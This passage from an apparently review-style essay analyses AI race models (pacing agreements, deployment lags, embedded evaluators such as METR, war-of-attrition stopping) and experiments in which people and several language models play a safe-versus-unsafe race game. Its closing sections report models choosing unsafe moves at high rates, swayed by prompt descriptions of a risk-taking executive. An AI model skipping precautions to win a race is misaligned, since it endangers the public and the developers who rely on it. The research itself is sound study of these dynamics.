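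The formulas also allow a leader to race for a while and pause later. This can be the best choice when the hazard just above the threshold is small, because the leader keeps its advantage slightly longer at little risk. Fudenberg and Koh show such a case with *g* = 0.9 and a leader that starts above the threshold. In the example with *g* = 0.5, solving their equations numerically shows that a leader on the threshold does best by either pacing at once or racing forever, whatever its lead. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, a leader never gains by racing first and pausing later.

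A proof in the paper's appendix shows that, in the pacing equilibrium, a larger lead never makes a racing leader pause, but it sometimes leaves the leader's choice unchanged. The paper's phase diagram maps that choice for each lead and each distance above the threshold, with the effective hazard set just over the upper cutoff. At that hazard, a leader on the threshold paces however large its lead. A larger lead reduces such a leader's restraint only in the middle regime.

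Even firms that are level with each other can choose to race rather than pause if they are too far above the threshold. In the example with *g* = 0.5, two such firms pause if they are a little above it but race if the distance is more than about 0.65, because safety would take at least 1.3 units of time to catch up and they would be in danger throughout. An agreement to pause is therefore easier to reach early.

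### Letting the leader keep its lead

The reversal also depends on the assumption that, in the pacing pattern, the firm behind races until it draws level, so the leader gives up its whole lead for safety. Suppose instead that both firms advance at speed *g* from their current positions, which preserves the lead, and that both race if either breaks the arrangement. The leader's profit then grows at 0.5 from the start. Whatever the size of its lead, pacing is worth 0.4 times its profit, more than the 0.345 times from racing. The same comparison holds for the firm behind, in multiples of its own smaller profit.

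This arrangement extends the paper's reasoning but is not one of its results. Fudenberg and Koh do prove a version for firms that both start at the safety threshold. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, the threat of a race can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing at every point. Freezing the lead resembles the pact that Stafford and Trager study, in which the leader shares old discoveries and the gap stays constant. The weakness of freezing the lead is that the firm behind must hold back while still below the safety threshold, where its progress endangers nobody.

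In the pacing pattern, when the leader slows down, a firm that is behind continues at full speed until it catches up. A promise of restraint by the leader alone therefore achieves less than in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where it leads rivals to slow down too.

Threats can also support cooperation that is profitable for the firms but dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the two firms take turns racing above the threshold, each waiting while the other races. If firms are patient enough and the hazard is constant, both earn more than they would by pacing, but they run a risk that pacing would have avoided.

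### Hidden capabilities

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, a company can build an AI system and use it internally for some time before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until a firm deploys a capability, rivals cannot see it, and it brings neither profit nor risk.

A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can then race unseen for *L* units of time. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the firm has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) that the rival cannot recover. With the same parameters and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, breaking the agreement is worth

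0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4*L*)

in the same kind of units as before. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.4. With no lag, a breach is worth only 0.345, because the rival answers at once. With a lag of 0.5 it is worth 0.395, and at about 0.61 it reaches 0.4. Pacing cannot survive a longer lag.

The next table repeats this calculation for other constant hazards. It also gives the largest lead at which a leader on the threshold would pace if it could see its rival's progress without delay.

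| Hazard above the threshold | Largest lead at which the leader paces | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Both limits rise steeply with the hazard. Firms that see a grave danger can pace even when one has a large lead and their information is poor, but if they see only a moderate danger, they need to be nearly level and to learn of each other's progress quickly.

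The lags can't be converted into months for actual companies. Firms in this example discount the future at a rate of 3 per unit of time. If a real firm's discount rate is 10 percent a year, one unit is 30 years and a lag of 0.61 is about 18 years. The hazard would then be only 3 percent a year, and the profit of a company racing alone would grow by about 7 percent a year, which is very unlike frontier AI. Fudenberg and Koh chose the parameters to illustrate the regimes, and only the direction of the effects applies to real companies.

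It is also unclear which regime real developers are in. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race at 75 percent in the main scenario and 25 percent in a more cautious one, and cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent. Over the same period, a 75 percent chance implies a cumulative hazard 4.8 times as high as a 25 percent chance, while the upper cutoff in Fudenberg and Koh's example is only twice the lower one. Two well-informed people could therefore place the same pair of companies in different regimes, with one concluding that the companies are bound to race and the other that they are almost certain to pace.

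### Transparency as a way to enforce restraint

In the one-shot models, publishing capabilities can raise the risk, because a leader that learns its rival is close cuts its precautions. With a deployment lag, better information helps, because a firm can respond to a rival's breach of an agreement only after seeing it. These findings are compatible because the first concerns what teams know about their positions before they make a single choice, with no chance to respond to each other, while the second concerns how soon a firm learns what its rival is doing now. Disclosure could therefore make an uncontrolled race more dangerous but still be necessary for any agreement to control it.

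Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. One way to commit is to admit an "embedded evaluator", an outside body that follows a company's internal research. They give METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) as an example. Such an evaluator would shorten the lag before others learn of a firm's progress.

Two features of the model limit this conclusion. Joint racing remains an equilibrium for every lag, so an evaluator makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. The model also assumes that a capability is harmless until the firm deploys it. METR's May 2026 report, which Fudenberg and Koh cite, assessed the risks of AI agents that companies run internally. If those risks are substantial, a hidden race is dangerous before any rival could respond, and an evaluator would help detect that danger as well as the breach.

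### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), two firms each advance at full speed until they stop, and can never start again. Safety does not improve on its own. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition pushes the technology only up to a certain point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and prefer to stop too, so neither goes further. That point can still be dangerous. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows as the technology advances. The firms stop when it reaches 0.3 if they split the market evenly whatever they do, but the limit can rise to 0.8 if a technological advantage wins a larger share.

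This restraint is weaker when a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground to its rival, and remains exposed to the hazard, until the rival finds out. If news is slow enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both firms stop still exist. In another example, firms discount profits at 0.1 per unit of time, and disaster strikes at a rate of 1 during a race. Racing forever is worth 1.2 times current profit, compared with 10 times if both firms stop at once. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average.

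If the units are years, this standard is easy to meet, even at a lower hazard. At a hazard of 0.55, barely enough to make the firms want to stop, the limit is still 6 years. But the example assumes that both firms agree on the danger and that each knows the other is rational.

When news travels faster, each firm is tempted instead to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped, because it gains some ground in the meantime. This leads to a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the wait is short when monitoring is fast, since the firm that holds out gains only the ground it can cover before it learns that its rival has stopped. Under some conditions on profits and risk, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average monitoring delay.

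### Doubts about the rival

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If firms think this likely enough, then in every equilibrium both race until disaster strikes, even when both are rational and monitoring is perfect. This is because each firm thinks its rival is too unlikely to stop if it stops first.

When the firms have some trust in each other, the effect of faster monitoring can reverse. In the example with a hazard of 1, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational.

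| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | What rational firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Both stop at once, or neither ever stops |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 | Neither ever stops |
| Less than 0.56 | One can stop first and the other follow when the news arrives, and there is a limit on how likely they are to race forever |

When news is slow, a firm that waits for confirmation keeps racing in great danger for a long time, so two rational firms may prefer to stop together at an agreed moment. Somewhat faster news makes waiting less dangerous, so each firm prefers to see the other stop first, and they no longer stop together. A firm is willing to stop first only when news is faster still, because it is then confident that a rational rival will soon follow. Even with instant news, Fudenberg and Koh can guarantee only that, at this level of trust, the chance of two rational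 firms racing forever is at most about 30 percent.

An 8 percent chance of facing a rational rival is very low, and it matters in this example only because the hazard is so high. With other numbers too, replacing an inspection scheme with a moderately faster one can encourage each side to wait for proof of the other's restraint.

These results also assume that the danger ends when development stops. If a technology stays dangerous after firms stop improving it, stopping prevents further increases in risk but does not remove the risk they have already created. Fudenberg and Koh show that a higher level of background risk then prolongs the race. Firms that may lose everything anyway have less future profit to protect, so they lose less by adding a little more risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, risk also continues during a pause, but the rising safety threshold eventually removes it.

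## What people and language models do in race experiments

The models discussed so far assume that developers work out their best choices in advance. Evolutionary models assume only that players copy whoever is doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race this way, and researchers have since had people and language models play a similar game.

### Races in which players copy success

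In Han and colleagues' race, two players choose SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. A player who chooses SAFE pays for precautions and advances at speed 1, while one who chooses UNSAFE pays nothing and advances at a higher speed, *s*. Both earn a little each round from intermediate products, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A player who is unsafe in every round has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings. If it is unsafe in half the rounds, the probability is half of *p*.

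Each player in a population of 100 follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. From time to time, a player compares its earnings with another player's, and the more the other player earns, the more likely the first is to adopt the other's strategy.

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the earnings from individual rounds. If everyone is safe, each player gets half the prize on average. If everyone is unsafe, each also gets half, but gets it *s* times sooner and keeps it with probability 1 − *p*. The players are therefore better off if all are safe when

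*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Safe play may still fail to spread. Suppose half the population is always safe and half always unsafe. A safe player gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, or a quarter on average. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, or three quarters on average, before allowing for speed and setbacks. Safe play earns more in this mixed population only when

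*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

With *s* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, unsafe play spreads even though every team would earn more if all played safe. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent because one unsafe team beats any number of safe ones.

In a long race, the earnings from each round matter more than the prize. In the main example, two safe players earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe players earn 2 each because they save the cost of precautions. When their choices differ, the safe player earns 0.6 and the unsafe one 2.4. If nobody detects unsafe play, a population of unsafe players earns more than a population of safe ones until *p* reaches 50 percent. But conditionally safe players can displace unsafe ones once *p* is above 25 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that long races can produce too much caution, and that regulators should encourage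 risk-taking when this happens.

This advice is weaker than it looks because the model includes only the players' earnings and leaves out harm to anyone else. Also, a conditionally safe player that meets an unsafe rival is unsafe from the second round on, yet the payoff formulas don't include its risk of a setback. If it carried the same risk as its rival, its threshold would rise from 25 to 50 percent, and the excess caution would disappear.

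In these races every player can meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* simulates players who race against, and copy, only their neighbors in a network. Arranging the players on a grid, where each has four neighbors, changes almost nothing. In short races, unsafe play becomes much less common when a few players have very many neighbors and most have few. The well-connected players tend to play safe in these races, and many others copy them.

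The improvement depends on hubs earning more by taking part in more races. When the simulation divides each player's earnings by its number of neighbors, the results are almost the same as on the grid. But in long races on uneven networks, unsafe play sometimes persists even when the risk is high enough that players would be better off playing safe.

A regulator would also have the most influence at hubs. In long races among 1,000 players, making the single best-connected player permanently safe usually makes the whole population safe, even when the players would earn more by taking risks. It is doubtful how far this applies to the most advanced AI systems, because only a handful of companies build them and each competes with all the others.

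In all of these evolutionary models, players start even. A player can get ahead only by being unsafe, and the strategies do not depend on who is ahead. Researchers therefore have to observe people playing to find out whether a player's position in the race changes their behavior.

### A race between pairs of people

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant. A safe move advanced the company by one step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The earnings per round were the same as in the example above, and after every round each player saw the other's move and progress.

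The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so the average length was nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or tied player could suffer a setback, which cost that player everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

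The next table shows the share of unsafe moves from the second round on. The last three columns give a player's expected earnings, in units, for three simple strategies.

| Maximum risk | Participants analyzed | Unsafe moves | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

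An unsafe move at high risk is not necessarily a mistake. Two players who were always unsafe would do badly at the higher risks, but a single unsafe move is tempting at any of them. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who makes one unsafe move against a rival who stays safe wins the whole prize but takes a 10 percent chance of a setback. The move raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

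Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. They added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. The share of unsafe moves was about eight percentage points higher in that group, which is only just statistically significant. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in unsafe moves is no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

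They had also predicted that people's attitude to risk would influence how often they made unsafe moves, but not in which direction. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice did not significantly predict unsafe play, whether or not the analysis included position and earlier moves. According to the estimates with both included, people who chose the riskiest gamble could have made anywhere from about 10 percentage points fewer unsafe moves to 5 points more than people who chose the safest. A taste for risk is therefore unlikely to have made people much more unsafe.

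### How position changed later moves

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rival's last move. If a player who was safe in the last round would now be unsafe 50 percent of the time when the rival had also been safe, the estimate rises to 65 percent (95 percent interval 56 to 73) when the rival had been unsafe.

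Some of this may reflect differences between pairs rather than a response to the rival. When the analysis accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimate falls to 57 percent and is no longer quite significant.

The effect of position depends on what the players did in the previous round. The following table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows the chance of an unsafe move for players who would make one half the time if they were level.

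| Own last move | Rival's last move | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 46% | 50% | 54% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 45% | 50% | 55% |

The paper's title matches only the results in the first two rows. After a safe move, players who were behind were more likely to make an unsafe move, and players who were ahead were less likely to. After an unsafe move, the estimated effects are reversed. When the two cases are combined, there is no clear effect of position, and the estimate for a player one step ahead is 52 percent instead of 50.

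Even the first row is uncertain. The 95 percent interval for a player one step ahead runs from 36 to just under 50 percent, and the result is not significant if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. There is somewhat stronger evidence that position has a different effect after safe moves than after unsafe ones. But all these results come from an exploratory analysis, and researchers who try several analyses sometimes find a pattern by chance.

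The reversal after unsafe moves may come from differences between people. Someone inclined to make unsafe moves gets ahead by making them and then makes more, so being ahead would be correlated with unsafe moves even if position had no effect. Fernández Domingos and Han include the first move in part of their analysis to allow for these differences, but one move is a rough measure of a person's inclination.

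They also built an evolutionary model of the experiment, adding a strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. In the model's standard setting, unsafe play is very common up to a maximum risk of about 60 percent and then drops almost to zero. The participants still chose unsafe moves 56 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 90 percent. The model comes close to their behavior only when success has little influence on which strategies players copy and players often change strategy at random. This gives limited support to the idea that people learned to play by imitating success.

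### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment in which each of seven language models played the two-player race against a copy of itself. The models were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three Gemini Flash models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. The paper calls them frontier models, although five of the seven come from their makers' smaller, cheaper lines.

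Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. They also responded differently to the maximum risk. The table gives the share of unsafe moves for people and for the five models with published figures at each level of maximum risk.

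| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's moves were unsafe at 10 percent, and almost none were at 90 percent. These results are closer than the human results to the evolutionary model's predictions at those two levels.

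A language model can match the human average and still play differently from people. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns in the first five rounds across all the games. People produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two. GPT-5.4-nano had the average closest to the human one, but more than half of its games fit none of the patterns.

Pham and colleagues also tested which facts about the game best predicted each player's next move. For people, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight and the gap in progress for 14 percent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rival's last move accounted for 51 percent and the gap for only 4 percent. The gap had no predictive weight for Claude Opus 5. It accounted for 44 percent for GPT-5-nano, but that figure means little because the method could not identify the model's rare unsafe moves.

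It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in another model, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. If any of the seven has a similar weakness, it could not reliably respond to being ahead or behind.

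### Races with three to five language models

Pham and colleagues ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, whereas developers in most of the theoretical models take more risks when they have more rivals.

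These races are a poor test of that prediction because the earnings per round also changed with the number of players. If everyone is safe, each player earns 0.33 per round with three players, nothing with four and −0.2 with five. The prompts also grew longer, and there was no comparable two-player race to use as a baseline.

Pham and colleagues also examined how position affected the two models' moves in races with more than two players. In some of these races, the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks. The next table combines the results from all three levels of maximum risk.

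| Model and prompt | First or tied for first | In between | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-taking executive | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Without the description, GPT-5-nano was more often unsafe when it was behind, while position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano. With the description, GPT-5-nano was more often unsafe when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues suggest that this is because frequent unsafe moves put a player in the lead, an explanation that may also apply to people.

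The description a model was given affected its play far more than its position in the race did. Pham and colleagues tested some models with six descriptions, ranging from very cautious to very risk-taking. Between those two extremes, the share of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's choices of gambles before the race had almost no relation to how they played.

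### Comparing the results with the theoretical models

In the basic model, a leader takes more precautions than its runner-up. The human results point in the same direction after a safe move. But in the basic model, a runner-up can become more careful as it falls further behind. With enmity at 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the runner-up's safety level from 0.3 to 0.4, and the leader becomes more careful too.

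In the basic model, a team leads because it is more capable, but participants in the experiment were equally capable, so whoever was ahead had made more unsafe moves. The experiment can therefore show how people behave after pulling ahead or falling behind, but not how careful a more capable developer would be.

The results are closer to the theory of Stafford and colleagues, in which a laggard gambles if it has a fair chance of winning and if losing is almost as bad as a disaster. Losing was nearly that bad in the experiment, if a setback counts as the disaster. The average payoffs then imply an enmity of roughly 0.85 to 0.96, where 1 means that losing is as bad as a disaster.

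But the laggard in that theory risks a disaster that would hurt it even if it was going to lose anyway. In the experiment, an unsafe move by a player who went on to lose carried no risk and earned 1.4 units more than a safe one, so a player who expected to lose had a good reason to be unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han favor fear of falling behind as the explanation, but their results cannot distinguish it from the simpler explanation that players were responding to this payoff.

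Fudenberg and Koh predict that a leader with a larger lead may be less willing to slow down. The experiment's estimates after unsafe moves look similar to this prediction, but the experiment does not test their theory. In their model, the leader keeps racing because its lead brings extra profit for as long as the lead lasts. In the experiment, a large lead paid no more than a small one, and the players faced no shared danger that a pause could reduce.

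The experiment is less relevant to all of these theories because a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk. People might take more care if their recklessness could also ruin their rival or the public, or they might take less because others would bear part of the harm. The stakes were also small. A participant who suffered a setback lost a few pounds after about 20 minutes' work, while an AI company or a government has far more to lose and makes such decisions through boards, lawyers and advisers.

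The results for language models are even less informative about how companies and governments would behave, because the models did not play like people. These results would matter more directly if developers let AI agents decide which precautions to skip. In that case, the developer's instructions might affect safety more than its position in the race.
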